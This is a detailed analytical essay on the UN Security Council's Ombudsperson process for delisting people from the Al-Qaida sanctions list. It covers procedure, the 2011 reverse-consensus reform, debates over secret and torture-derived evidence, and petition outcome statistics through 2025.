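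**Receipt.** The shopkeeper writes directly to the Office of the Ombudsperson and does not need his government's support. He can hire a lawyer but may have to find one who will work for free. Of the first 30 petitioners, 21 had lawyers, according to *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism* (Emmerson, 2012), a report to the UN General Assembly by its independent expert on the subject. Many of the lawyers were unpaid because the UN had no fund for them.

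The Ombudsperson contacts the Committee's members, the designating state, the countries where the shopkeeper lives and holds nationality, and any other government or UN body likely to have relevant information. They can send information and say whether they think he should stay on the list, but governments choose which intelligence to share. The Monitoring Team checks the facts in his petition. Information gathering lasts four months, and the Ombudsperson can extend it by two. Resolution 1904 originally allowed only two months.

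**Dialogue.** For the next two months, the Ombudsperson discusses the case with the shopkeeper, in person if possible. The Ombudsperson passes him questions from governments, the Committee and the Monitoring Team, and takes his answers back to them. This is his main chance to explain himself, since he has no right to appear before the Committee. The Ombudsperson may extend this stage once, by up to two months.

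The Ombudsperson then writes a confidential report for the Committee, called the comprehensive report. It summarises the information and, where confidentiality allows, identifies the sources. It describes the contacts with the shopkeeper, sets out the main arguments and recommends keeping or removing his name. The United Nations (2024) report on the office's work to September of that year cites paragraph 8 of annex II as the current basis for these reports.

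The Ombudsperson's recommendation concerns whether the shopkeeper belongs on the list today, not whether the Committee was right to list him originally. The shopkeeper can therefore succeed by showing that he has cut his ties with Al-Qaida, but if he never had any, he will not get a ruling that the Committee made a mistake. The Council did not set a test for delisting, so the first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, had to devise the evidentiary standard herself. In 2012 the rules did not allow her to show petitioners the report or tell them what she had recommended.

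Once the Ombudsperson's report is available in all the official UN languages, Committee members have 15 days to read it before the Chair puts it on the agenda. The Ombudsperson presents the report in person, and the Committee must finish considering it within 30 days of receiving it.

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, the petitioner stays on the list. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal and no member of the sanctions committee objects, the petitioner comes off after ten days. If a member objects, the petitioner comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep the listing or one of them has the question sent to the Security Council, which then has another 60 days to decide.

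The Ombudsperson tells the shopkeeper the result and passes on the Committee's reasons. Emmerson found that the Committee had to give reasons only when it refused a petition, although in practice it also gave brief ones when it agreed to a removal. He wanted it to publish full reasons in every case.

The time limits for a petition that succeeds add up as follows, leaving aside any time needed to translate the report:

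| Stage | Quickest standard course | Longest course |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 4 months | 6 months |
| Dialogue and drafting | 2 months | 4 months |
| Committee's consideration | 15 days | 30 days |
| Wait before the name comes off | 10 days | 60 days |
| Decision by the Security Council | none | 60 days |
| **Total** | **just under 7 months** | **about 15 months** |

A petition can finish sooner because later resolutions let the Ombudsperson shorten the first two stages, for example when no designating state objects to the removal. Two well-known early petitioners had waits in the middle of the range. Abousfian Abdelrazik, the Canadian who had been stranded in his country's embassy in Khartoum, waited about ten months, and Yassin Kadi waited ten and a half. Both men remained under sanctions throughout the process.

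### The change of 2011

Prost, a Canadian former prosecutor and judge at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, took office in the summer of 2010. Under resolution 1904 she could only make observations, and a single Committee member could still block a removal.

As the US Treasury had predicted, the new office did not calm the critics. In March 2010 the Swiss parliament told its government to stop applying the sanctions to certain people from the end of that year. According to Huber and Rodiles, these were people who had been on the list for more than three years without facing justice, had no independent body to appeal to, had not been accused by any judicial authority, and were not the subject of any new incriminating evidence. In September an EU court ruled in Kadi's second case that the Ombudsperson did not provide effective judicial review.

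Prost also pushed for change. She read her mandate broadly and used her reports to address whether a listing was still justified, even though she had no formal power to make recommendations. Lang's interviewees recalled that she told Council members she disliked the consensus rule and would say so in public if they did not reform it within a reasonable time.

The court rulings and the Ombudsperson's own lobbying explain the reform better than her early results do. Lang also argues that her results unsettled the permanent members, since 17 of her first 20 reports favoured delisting, but that count runs to July 2012, a year after the reform. Eckert and colleagues' case list shows only two removals before the Council changed the rule, both on 14 June 2011. Her early reports may still have worried some governments.

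In the spring of 2011, negotiators discussed bolder ideas than their predecessors had, such as binding decisions by the Ombudsperson and an expiry date for every listing. Binding decisions proved unacceptable. China's deputy ambassador reportedly asked his British and French colleagues whether the proposed reforms would solve the problem with the judges. They could not guarantee that.

In return for its agreement, Russia wanted the Council to move the Taliban to a separate list without access to the Ombudsperson. The Council did so, but publicly presented the split as a way to encourage the Taliban to join peace efforts in Afghanistan. According to one of Lang's interviewees, a central motive was that Russia had proposed most of the Taliban names and refused to expose them to the stronger review. The reform was meant to make the sanctions fairer, but it left some people on the Taliban list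 worse off because they had to go back to the Focal Point.

### One supporter instead of one opponent

Resolution 1989 gave the Ombudsperson the power to recommend and turned the voting rule around. This is the rule known as reverse consensus. Its effect is easiest to see if the Ombudsperson concludes that the shopkeeper should come off the list and some members of the Committee disagree:

| Members opposed to removal | Under resolution 1904 (2009) | Under resolution 1989 (2011) |
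|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15 | He stays on the list | He comes off after 60 days |
| 14 of 15 | He stays on the list | He comes off after 60 days |
| 15 of 15 | He stays on the list | He stays on the list |

The first rule required consensus to remove a petitioner from the list, so a single member could block his removal, but the second requires consensus to keep him listed, so one member's support is enough to get him off. Diplomats also no longer have to persuade a reluctant government to vote to remove an alleged terrorist, because that government can object, lose and tell its public that it tried to stop the removal.

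The right-hand column applies only if nobody takes the case to the full Security Council, where a decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Emmerson saw this as a serious weakness. If a permanent member were the only one opposing the shopkeeper's removal, it could take the case to the Council and veto the removal there.

The case of Saad al-Faqih, a Saudi dissident living in Britain, came close to testing this. The Committee had listed him in December 2004, after the website of his organisation, the Movement for Reform in Arabia, carried statements by Al-Qaida and Iraqi militants. When Prost recommended his removal, Saudi Arabia, which did not sit on the Committee, objected strongly. Eckert and colleagues report that 11 of the 15 members took its side, including the United States. Britain, Germany, Guatemala and South Africa supported Prost. The opponents could not get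 the whole Committee to agree, none of them sent the case to the Council, and al-Faqih came off the list on 1 July 2012. Under resolution 1904, any one of the 11 could have kept him listed.

Neither the Committee nor the Council has ever overturned a recommendation to delist. Eckert and colleagues reported this in 2012, and Biersteker and van den Herik confirmed in 2026 that it was still true.

Resolution 1989 also applied reverse consensus to delisting requests from the government that had proposed the name. Belgium had proposed listing Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a Belgian couple, and then spent years trying to get them removed. If the rule had existed in 2005, other members could have stopped Belgium only by opposing it unanimously or by taking the case to the Council.

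### Whether a recommendation can be an effective remedy

Human rights law gives people the right to an effective remedy, meaning that someone with the authority to put a wrong right must be able to examine their complaint. Biersteker and van den Herik say this normally requires a final decision by a body other than the one that imposed the sanctions. They concede that the Ombudsperson does not meet that test in law, because the Council can reject a recommendation. But they regard the process as an effective remedy in practice, because the Council has never done so.

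The record supports them. The Committee has never rejected a recommendation, but that is not very surprising, because rejection would take the agreement of 15 governments that often distrust one another. The strongest evidence is that 11 governments had a reason to send al-Faqih's case to the Security Council and none did, although a single government can send a case there. This suggests that members had come to treat the Ombudsperson's recommendation as final.

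The record might also be unbroken because Ombudspersons avoid recommendations that the Committee would reject. Al-Faqih's case counts against this, since Prost backed him despite strong opposition. But it is only one case, decided under the first Ombudsperson, and the reports that would show how later Ombudspersons handled unpopular petitioners are confidential.

Biersteker is judging a reform he helped bring about. The Watson reports argued for a UN review mechanism before the Council created one. The Swiss foreign ministry paid for the 2026 research, and Switzerland belongs to the like-minded group. Calling the result a remedy is Biersteker's opinion, though the facts about overturned recommendations do not depend on it.

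Even a recommendation that always succeeds only ends the sanctions. A court could also compensate a petitioner for a lost business or declare that he should never have been on the list. Huber and Rodiles argued that the original office fell short of an effective remedy partly because it could not lift sanctions or award compensation. The 2011 reform largely fixed the first problem but did nothing about compensation.

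Emmerson rejected the argument from practice altogether. He relied on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, which had held that a tribunal must be able to give a binding decision. On that court's reasoning, a tribunal does not look independent if the executive can overturn its decisions, even if the executive rarely does so. The Committee had placed people on the list and could still vote on their removal, so it remained a judge in its own cause. A longer run of accepted recommendations would not answer this objection, which concerns what the Committee is allowed to do.

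He found Prost independent-minded and determined to be fair, but he was concerned that petitioners were relying on the restraint of governments that could change their minds. He also worried that, in a disputed case, a state could withhold intelligence from the Ombudsperson, show it privately to other members of the Committee and persuade them to reject her recommendation. The petitioner would then lose because of evidence that neither he nor the Ombudsperson had seen.

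Emmerson proposed making the Ombudsperson's decisions final and renaming the post the Independent Designations Adjudicator. Some Council members argued that the UN Charter did not allow the Council to delegate its powers this way. Emmerson replied that the Council would accept the limit voluntarily and could withdraw it by passing another resolution. The adjudicator would also review the decisions of the Committee, a subordinate body, and not those of the Council itself. These points answer the legal objection well, but the political objection was harder to overcome because governments had refused to consider binding decisions only a year earlier.

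Emmerson has the better legal argument, and Biersteker and van den Herik do not really dispute it. The difference may seem academic to someone like the shopkeeper, because a favourable recommendation has so far always led to removal from the list. It matters more to a judge who is deciding whether to leave the case to the UN and has to consider what would happen if the Committee said no.

The Council has never made the decisions final, but it has given the office more time between renewals. In 2012 the mandate came up for renewal every 18 months. Emmerson thought this too short for the office to appear independent and asked for at least three years. In June 2024 resolution 2734 extended the mandate by 36 months, with Russia abstaining (United Nations, 2024). The extension runs to 17 June 2027, but the current Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum of Malaysia, will have to leave four months earlier.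 Guterres (2024), in *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, reappointed him until 13 February 2027, the longest period the UN's rules allowed.

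## How the Ombudsperson handles secret evidence

The Ombudsperson's recommendations to delist have always succeeded, so the evidence behind them matters a great deal. Much of the case against a petitioner may be classified, and the Ombudsperson cannot force a government to disclose it. The office therefore negotiates access with each government separately and gives little weight to accusations that no government will explain.

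### Access by negotiation

Resolution 1989 urged governments to give the Ombudsperson relevant confidential information but did not oblige them to do so, even when, as Emmerson pointed out, the information might decide the case. O'Reilly (2013), in *UN Sanctions, Human Rights and the Ombudsperson*, summarised a talk at the London think tank Chatham House in which Kimberly Prost explained how she gathered information as Ombudsperson. She sent governments formal letters and followed up with emails, phone calls and visits. She also searched public sources and pressed the Monitoring Team, which had to give her information. She said that persistence helped and that even governments caught up in the Arab Spring had replied.

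The replies were often too general to test. Prost called this her biggest problem, because she thought a review had little substance unless the reviewer could see the raw material. But governments have their own laws on who may read their secrets, so in 2011 she began signing arrangements with them to settle the terms of access in advance.

Emmerson found that under these arrangements the Ombudsperson typically may not pass confidential material to the petitioner or to other members of the Committee, or refer to it in the comprehensive report, unless the government that supplied it agrees. That government also checks any questions about the material before the Ombudsperson puts them to the petitioner. The arrangements apply to the office, so they carry over to each new Ombudsperson.

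None of this obliges governments to share secret evidence with the Ombudsperson. Hollenberg (2015), in *The Security Council's 1267/1989 Targeted Sanctions Regime*, noted that the one agreement public at the time covered only how the Ombudsperson must treat material the government chose to hand over. Governments that show secrets to outsiders often let them read a file in a secure room but not take a copy. The Ombudsperson's office publishes only the country and date for most of its arrangements, so it is hard to tell which governments impose this condition.

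The dates come from the United Nations' *Arrangements/Agreements for Access to Confidential/Classified/Sensitive Information*, a list on the office's website:

| Year | Governments that signed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Switzerland, Belgium, Austria, United Kingdom, Costa Rica, New Zealand | 6 |
| 2012 | Germany, Australia, Portugal, Liechtenstein, France, Netherlands | 12 |
| 2014 | Finland, Luxembourg, Ireland | 15 |
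| 2015 | Denmark, United States | 17 |
| 2016 | Canada | 18 |
| 2017 | Romania | 19 |
| 2020 | Italy | 20 |
| 2022 | Iraq | 21 |

Syria has also been willing to share information case by case since January 2016. The official count in *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (Malanjum, 2025) is slightly higher, at 22 arrangements plus the one with Syria. By then Malanjum, who had announced his resignation from the post effective October 2025, had sent a model text to several more governments, including three in South-East Asia.

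Fifteen of the 21 governments on the list are European. Russia and China are not on it, although both have permanent seats on the Committee. Also absent are Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, whose security services have long experience of jihadist groups, and every other country in Africa. Governments without an arrangement can still send information in a particular case, but, as Malanjum has warned, they have to work out the terms while the time limits on the petition are running.

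The most serious gap in the early years was the absence of the United States, which proposed names for the list more often than any other state. It signed an arrangement to share confidential information with the Ombudsperson only in November 2015, after Prost had left. In 2013 Prost called its absence a serious and continuing problem, but argued that it did not harm petitioners, because information too vague to assess could not keep anyone on the list.

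A signature does not guarantee that useful information will arrive. Malanjum's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) recorded 37 requests to governments in six cases between September 2023 and March 2024. He received 21 submissions containing information, some from the same governments. Eight governments said they had nothing to share, and 18 had not yet answered in the pending cases. Most of the requests concerned new petitions, so some of the missing replies may only have been delayed. But his next *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) counted seven governments that never replied in the two cases he completed over the following six months.

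Designating states should have the most to say, since they made the accusation. Malanjum approached seven of them in the earlier period, and five answered. Their replies ranged from detailed information to only a statement of their position on the request.

### A reasonable and credible basis

The Council told Prost only that criminal standards of proof did not apply. She decided to ask whether there was "sufficient information to provide a reasonable and credible basis" for keeping the person on the list. She drew on the "reasonable grounds" test from common-law countries such as Britain and Canada, and the "serious and credible evidence" test from the civil law of continental Europe.

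"Information" is broader than evidence. It includes material that a criminal court might refuse to hear, such as an intelligence assessment or an informant's second-hand story, and Prost did not consider herself bound by formal rules of evidence. "Sufficient" applies to the material as a whole, so several modest pieces can together be enough. A "credible" basis is reliable enough to act on. Emmerson reported that Prost looked for specific detail and gave little weight to vague, anonymous or unsourced claims unless something else corroborated them.

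"Reasonable" concerns the step from the facts to the conclusion. A bank record might prove beyond doubt that a man sent money to his cousin, but it would not give a reasonable basis for listing him unless something connected the cousin, and the sender's intentions, to Al-Qaida. Finally, the basis has to support the listing itself, which requires an association as the Council defines it. That broad definition covers any form of support for Al-Qaida or for one of its cells, affiliates or splinter groups.

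The Ombudsperson applies this standard afresh to the case as it stands today. A court reviewing a government decision often asks only whether officials acted reasonably on the information they had, and may defer to their judgement. Prost did not have to defer to the Committee, and petitioners could give her new explanations. This also helps governments, because they can defend a weak listing with intelligence they obtained years later. Lang treats the fresh review as a way to protect petitioners while respecting the sensibilities of states. A government can accept the removal of a name without anyone declaring that it was wrong to propose it.

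Past conduct still counts because it can support an inference that the association continues. The inference is usually weaker when the conduct was minor or long ago. A petitioner can weaken it further by showing that he has broken with the group, for instance by testifying against its members or cutting off contact with them. A mere declaration that he has broken with the group is easy to fake, so the Ombudsperson has to judge whether it is sincere. Malanjum considers face-to-face interviews critical for assessing a petitioner's credibility and state of mind.

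Malanjum clarified in September 2024 that a petitioner who was never involved with the group, and so has nothing to renounce, can also succeed. Once the Ombudsperson has heard the petitioner's side, the information may be too weak to show that he ever had a link to the group. The Ombudsperson can say so in the report without ruling on the original listing. The Ombudsperson is also not bound by a national court's findings. Malanjum looked at the information behind a judgment and weighed it against everything else, since the court may have applied a different standard to a different question.

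### Between suspicion and proof

A criminal court must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a speech published by the United Nations (2016), Prost's successor, the French judge Catherine Marchi-Uhel, said she found the jobs of criminal judge and Ombudsperson "surprisingly similar", even though criminal judges deal with punishment after a crime and the Ombudsperson reviews preventive measures that ideally come before one.

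In most civil claims, the judge must find the allegation more likely to be true than not, a standard known as the balance of probabilities. The Ombudsperson's standard has no such threshold. If the information made it about 40% likely that a man had financed a terrorist cell, a civil court would reject the allegation, but an Ombudsperson might find a reasonable and credible basis for it, although neither would put a number on the decision.

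Emmerson agreed with Prost that mere suspicion was too low a bar and that listing and delisting should have the same standard. But he said her wording did not make clear which of several familiar tests between suspicion and criminal proof she meant. He argued that sanctions this severe, with no end date, were close to a punishment and required the highest standard the Council's resolutions allowed. He proposed the balance of probabilities, along with a requirement that the sanctions be proportionate. The proportionality requirement would let an Ombudsperson recommend removing a man who had once made a small donation if the sanctions were ruining him without protecting anyone.

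Prost replied that her standard seemed to have worked. It does protect people against bare assertion, because an allegation without detail or corroboration would fail under either test. The choice of test would matter most when the information is specific but incomplete. Outsiders also most need to know where Ombudspersons draw the line in those cases, but they can't find out because the reports are confidential. Emmerson is right that "reasonable and credible" leaves the position of that line too open.

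### What the petitioner finds out

A petitioner starts with the narrative summary and learns more during the dialogue stage. Prost sometimes sent information before the interview and at other times put the case to the petitioner through her questions. Some petitioners gave her important documents she had not obtained from anyone else. Several said it was the first time in years that anyone had listened to their side.

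At first Prost could reveal which government had proposed the listing only if that government agreed. The Council reversed the rule in December 2012, allowing the Ombudsperson to tell the petitioner unless the government objected. Knowing which government it was can help a petitioner respond. For example, a dissident who learns that his own government accused him can explain why it might want to silence him.

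Prost and the petitioners' lawyers disagreed about whether this was enough. She was satisfied that in every case she had completed by May 2013, the petitioner fully knew the case against him, even where she had received confidential material. Lawyers told Emmerson that they had to guess at the accusations, which one described as "speculative lawyering". Emmerson could not tell who was right because the process was closed to him. Both accounts may have been honest, since Prost had read the material and knew that her questions covered it, while a lawyer who heard only the questions could not know whether there was more.

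The European Court of Human Rights held in *A v. United Kingdom* (2009) that a person must receive enough information to answer the allegations effectively, even in a terrorism case. The UN rules contain no such minimum. Prost accepted that a future case might rest so heavily on secret material that she could not explain the case to the petitioner.

Governments also have no duty to tell the Ombudsperson about information that would help the petitioner, and lawyers convinced Emmerson that some governments had withheld important material of this kind. The "reasonable and credible" standard offers little protection, because an informant's detailed report may look convincing if the Ombudsperson does not know that a second informant blamed someone else. Emmerson wanted to require governments to say whether they held such material, and to make a refusal to disclose it a ground for delisting.

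Under resolution 2734 of June 2024, petitioners receive the comprehensive report after the decision, whether they win or lose, with security-sensitive passages removed. Previously they received only a summary. Malanjum called the redacted report a nearly complete overview of what the Committee had seen. But even the unredacted report omits material that a government would not allow into it.

The petitioner also receives the report too late to respond to it before the Committee decides. In one case the Committee decided on 5 July 2024 to keep a man on the list, and he received the redacted report with the formal notice 13 days later. He could use it to prepare another petition, but a repeat request must contain new information. Some governments now receive the report earlier. In 2016 a designating state outside the Committee had to request a copy and needed the Committee's approval, according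 to the United Nations (2016). Since 2024 the office has sent the report to the designating state, the petitioner's home governments and any other government that supplied substantive information as soon as the Committee gets it. Their representatives can attend the Ombudsperson's presentation and make a statement before the petitioner has seen the report.

The public sees none of these reports. Malanjum proposed publishing redacted versions in cases the petitioner had won, but he recognised that governments might share less if they expected publication.

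### One petition, three kinds of cooperation

The effect of a government's cooperation is easiest to see when the other facts of a case stay the same. Suppose the Tunis shopkeeper's narrative summary accuses him of sending $9,000 to an Al-Qaida cell in Libya in 2014. He says the money was for a shipment of cloth and produces an invoice. The designating state opposes his removal.

**The state shares its file.** The Ombudsperson goes to a secure room at the state's embassy to read an informant's report and listen to a recorded phone call. The informant heard about the payment secondhand, but on the call the shopkeeper tells a member of the cell that the money is on its way. The state will not let the Ombudsperson mention the call, but it approves a question about whether the shopkeeper knew the cell member. The shopkeeper says he knew the man only as a cloth trader.

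The Ombudsperson can now check the invoice. If shipping records show that the cloth arrived, the call was probably about an ordinary purchase, and the case for keeping the shopkeeper on the list is weak. If the cloth never existed, the call and the informant's report support each other, and the Ombudsperson will probably recommend keeping him on the list. But the shopkeeper never hears the recording, so he cannot say whether the voice is someone else's.

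**The state shares only its conclusion.** It writes that reliable intelligence shows the shopkeeper financed the cell. The Ombudsperson cannot tell whether this rests on a phone call or a rumour, and under Prost's approach such a claim carries little weight by itself. If the shopkeeper has a plausible invoice, he should win. The result could change if another source, such as bank records from a trial in Tunisia, supported the claim.

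**If the state shares nothing**, the Ombudsperson has only the narrative summary, the shopkeeper's answer and the findings of the office's own research. Malanjum says that once a petitioner has given his side, the designating state and other governments must counter it, or at least explain why the summary still justifies the listing. If no government does so and nothing else supports the accusation, the shopkeeper should come off the list.

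Prost's defence is therefore strong when a government refuses to cooperate, because withholding evidence weakens the government's case, which also gives it a reason to share. But a dangerous person may come off the list because a government is protecting an informant, and the Ombudsperson may not be able to distinguish that government from one with no evidence.

The protection is weaker when a government does cooperate. An Ombudsperson who has seen the file is less likely to make a mistake, but the shopkeeper can now lose because of a phone call he never heard about. Each new arrangement makes such a loss more likely. Prost was speaking before the United States signed, so her assurance that petitioners had known the case against them is little evidence about the years since.

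The rule that only shared information counts binds only the Ombudsperson, so governments on the Committee can still exchange intelligence privately, as Emmerson feared. The Monitoring Team told Emmerson that a state unwilling to share critical information with the Ombudsperson would have to give it to Committee members or accept that sanctions were not the right tool in that case.

### Preventive sanctions and torture

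In *Between Law and the Exception* (2013), Gavin Sullivan and Marieke de Goede warned that the standard might entrench preventive sanctions and let in material obtained by torture. Their concern about entrenchment is that a test designed around intelligence makes it look normal to restrict people indefinitely for what they might do, so even a successful petition can strengthen the sanctions system.

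The office's history gives this some support, since the American diplomats who backed it wanted to save the sanctions. Prost considered the sanctions an important tool and wanted the Council to use them accurately and credibly rather than abolish them. She also thought that governments had begun to weigh the chance of a later petition when they proposed a name, which would help people who never petition.

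A better review process can make sanctions fairer, but it can also make them last longer. Whether the added durability is a fault depends on whether the Council should restrict people without a conviction at all. But the sanctions had already lasted a decade without an Ombudsperson, so refusing to improve the review would have been an unreliable way to end them, and the people on the list would have suffered for it.

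A more specific objection concerns torture. Emmerson reported in September 2012 that Prost did not automatically exclude information that might have come from torture. She questioned the government that supplied it, considered how reliable it was and looked for independent corroboration. Emmerson was gravely concerned because the UN Convention against Torture bars the use of statements made under torture as evidence in any proceedings. He also thought that relying on such material made the recipient complicit and created a market for it. In his view, these statements should be excluded even if they were true.

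By May 2013 Prost was describing a firmer policy. She would investigate any petitioner's claim of torture, and would take into account a government's failure to answer when she assessed its material. She would give no weight to material she found had come from torture. To make that finding, she used the same test of sufficient information as for the listing itself.

Emmerson and Prost still disagreed about what to do when it is unclear whether evidence was obtained by torture. Suppose the case against a petitioner includes a prisoner's statement from a country known for torture, and nobody will say how the interrogators obtained it. Emmerson would exclude the statement unless the designating state could show that no torture took place. Under Prost's policy, the Ombudsperson could still consider it, perhaps with reduced weight, unless there was enough information to conclude that torture had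 occurred. Emmerson's rule is safer because the designating state is usually the only party that can find out how a statement was obtained, although the rule would sometimes exclude statements that prisoners gave freely.

Emmerson and Prost also disagreed about the facts. Petitioners' lawyers convinced Emmerson that governments had used intelligence obtained through torture to justify listings. Prost said that nothing she had received looked suspicious, but conceded that such intelligence might reach her unnoticed, as it might reach a court. Both could be right, since a government could have relied on such intelligence for a listing without ever showing it to her.

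### Moving the review to national courts

Hollenberg argued that the UN was highly unlikely to solve the problem of secrecy within its existing structure, and proposed moving the review to national courts. The designating state would first act against the person under its own law, and its courts would hear any challenge. The Committee would add the name to the list only after that. The secret material would never have to leave the country, so the government would have less reason to withhold it.

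The courts might use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who can read the secret file and argue for the person concerned. Canada invented the system, and Britain adopted it after *Chahal*. Its main weakness, Hollenberg noted, is that advocates generally cannot take instructions from the person after reading the file. The shopkeeper's advocate could listen to the phone call and challenge the government's interpretation of it, but could not ask him whether the voice was his. The UN process offers less, since nobody there has the job of arguing against the secret material on his behalf.

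Emmerson had already judged national review an inadequate substitute, because the government carrying out the sanctions may not have the file or may not be allowed to disclose it. That objection applies less to Hollenberg's plan, which sends the case to the courts of the state that made the accusation. It would still apply if that state had received its intelligence from a foreign service that refused to allow its disclosure.

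A greater difficulty is that any UN member can propose a name, including states without independent judges. A government could have its own courts approve the listing of a political opponent and present the judgment to the Committee as proof. The shopkeeper would also have to bring his case in a foreign country, perhaps one that would not let him in. Until the Committee acted, he could move any money he held outside the designating state.

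Kadi's case suggests that a court and the Ombudsperson can reach different results. In March 2012 an American court upheld US sanctions against him in full. Seven months later he came off the UN list through the Ombudsperson process. The court and the Ombudsperson applied different tests and may have seen different material, so neither was necessarily wrong. But if UN listings had depended on the American courts, he could well have stayed under sanctions worldwide.

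## Outcomes, delays and independence in the Ombudsperson's own reports

The Ombudsperson has reported to the Security Council about every six months since January 2011, according to the index in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Historical Guide of the Ombudsperson Process*. The running totals in these reports are the fullest public record of the petitions' outcomes. Overall, more than two-thirds of petitions succeeded, but the success rate fell to about half after early 2018, and far fewer people now apply.

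### How many petitioners won

By February 2018 the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) had recorded decisions on 74 petitions. The total reached 84 in February 2021, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021), and 100 in March 2024, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024). A year later Malanjum counted 105. Subtracting each total from the next gives the results for each period:

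| Period | Decided | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to February 2018 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
| February 2018 to February 2021 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| February 2021 to March 2024 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| March 2024 to March 2025 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| **Total** | **105** | **72** | **33** | **69%** |

The Committee removed another petitioner from the list on 9 June 2025 (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*), bringing the total to 73 successful petitions out of 106.

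The Committee has never overturned a recommendation to delist, so the table in effect shows how often the Ombudspersons favoured the petitioner. At the earlier success rate, about 24 of the 31 petitions decided between February 2018 and March 2025 would have succeeded, but only 15 did. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap that wide would have had less than a one in a hundred chance of occurring.

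### Why the success rate fell

The simplest explanation is that the strongest cases came first. When the office opened in 2010, the list contained many names the Committee had added in a hurry after September 2001, often with little explanation. People with a good answer to the accusation had waited years for someone to hear it. Those who won left the list, while those who lost stayed on and could apply again.

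If this is right, the success rate should have started high and declined over several years, and it roughly did. Prost favoured delisting in 17 of her first 20 reports, and about three-quarters of the next 54 petitions succeeded. The decline was visible before 2018. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2016) reported that four people came off the list and three stayed on in the period to January 2016, and the United Nations counted two removals and one refusal in the following six months.

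Two of the eight petitions that the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2017) accepted in the six months to January 2017 were repeat requests from people whose first attempts had failed. Because the totals count petitions rather than people, one person can account for more than one refusal.

A change of Ombudsperson explains less. Prost left in mid-2015, and her successor, Marchi-Uhel, submitted only two reports in the period to January 2016. Most of the seven decisions in that period must have rested on Prost's reports, yet three of the seven went against the petitioner. Later, about half the decisions went against the petitioner under both Daniel Kipfer Fasciati of Switzerland, who took over in 2018, and Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia. They could both have been stricter than Prost and Marchi-Uhel, but it would be a coincidence if they were stricter by the same amount.

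Newer listings may also be harder to challenge, since governments may hold fresher intelligence on associates of ISIL than on someone accused of helping Al-Qaida in the 1990s. Someone listed recently has also had less time to show a break with the group. Malanjum described two unusual petitions. The Council had named one petitioner directly in a resolution, so there was no designating state to defend the listing. Malanjum could not contact the other petitioner directly for security reasons, and spoke to a relative and a lawyer instead. Two petitions do not establish a trend, and the office does not publish the listing dates of the people who lost, which are needed to test the idea properly.

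Two other changes may have contributed. More governments agreed to share secret files, including the United States in November 2015. An Ombudsperson who can read the file will sometimes find a case for keeping a petitioner on the list that a vague summary would not have supported. The share of petitioners with a lawyer also fell, from 21 of the first 30 to 43 of the next 82. Malanjum thought lawyers helped petitioners present their reasons clearly and consistently, and his office was preparing an online workshop to recruit more lawyers to work for free.

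The best-supported explanation is that the stronger cases came first, which fits the gradual decline and requires no change in how the office worked. But access to secret files grew over the same years, and the two explanations cannot be separated using the published figures. If the strong cases ran out, the office was doing its job, but if petitioners began to lose because of material they could not see, the review became better informed but less fair to them.

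### What outsiders cannot check

The Committee issues a press release whenever it removes a name, so anyone can check the successful petitions. But the office does not name petitioners who lose or withdraw unless they agree, and the comprehensive reports are confidential whatever the result. Outsiders therefore cannot verify the total of 33 refusals or learn the reasons for any of them.

The secrecy protects people who may not want their neighbours or employers to know that they asked to come off a terrorist list and failed. It also prevents outsiders from finding out whether two petitioners with similar histories received the same answer, how often a refusal depended on evidence the petitioner never heard about, or whether an Ombudsperson has ever recommended keeping a name on the list to avoid a dispute with a powerful government.

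The success rate does not measure how many listings were mistakes, because it combines petitioners who never had any link to Al-Qaida with those who had one and broke it off. Petitioners also choose to apply, so their 69% success rate does not mean that 69% of the people on the list should be removed.

The 72 successful petitions removed 67 people and 28 entities, along with one entity that was already on the list under another name. There are more names than petitions because one petition can cover several organisations. All 28 entities had been removed by February 2018, and only people were removed through the office in the following seven years. Five other cases do not count as successful or unsuccessful. In four of them, the Committee removed the person before the Ombudsperson process was complete, and in the fifth, the petitioner withdrew after the report was submitted.

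### How long a petition takes

Malanjum and his office published the main dates for each recent petition. The six that arrived between May 2023 and February 2024 took an average of almost 14 months from the day the office sent them to the Committee until the decision:

| Petition | Result | Months until the Ombudsperson's report | Days from the report to the decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
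| 106 | Refused | 10 | 101 | 13 months |
| 107, Yassine Chekkouri | Removed | 10 | 122 | 14 months |
| 108 | Refused | 10 | 79 | 12½ months |
| 109, Lionel Dumont | Removed | 10 | 116 | 14 months |
| 110 | Removed | almost 12 | 129 | 16 months |
| 111 | Refused | 10 | 85 | 13 months |

The result for petition 110 is an inference. It was the only petition awaiting the Committee's decision in March 2025, so it almost certainly led to the removal in June.

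Kadi and Abdelrazik each waited about ten months in the office's early years. The recent petitions took longer, partly because extensions had become routine. Malanjum spent the full six months gathering information in all six cases, instead of the standard four. The dialogue took at least the full four months in nearly every case, instead of the standard two. Malanjum could not shorten the information-gathering stage in the pending cases because a designating state had opposed the request or had not supported it.

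Translation caused much of the delay after that. The Committee's time limits start only after translation, and the UN's shortage of cash slowed the translators. Malanjum waited between 56 and 101 days to present each of the five reports whose presentation dates he published. The same problem delayed his decisions on whether to accept new petitions. He asked governments to send information in English where they could, but this did not speed up the translation of his own reports.

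The cash shortage also delayed one petitioner's interview. The Secretariat told Malanjum that it had no money for his trip, so he cancelled meetings with the petitioner, a character witness and the authorities in the country's capital. The Committee granted two extra months, and he made the trip when money became available. Judging by the dates, this was probably petition 110, the slowest of the six. The petitioner had agreed to the extension, and Malanjum did not think it made the process unfair, but he warned against treating it as a precedent. Video calls are a poor substitute for travel, partly because some governments will discuss sensitive information only in person.

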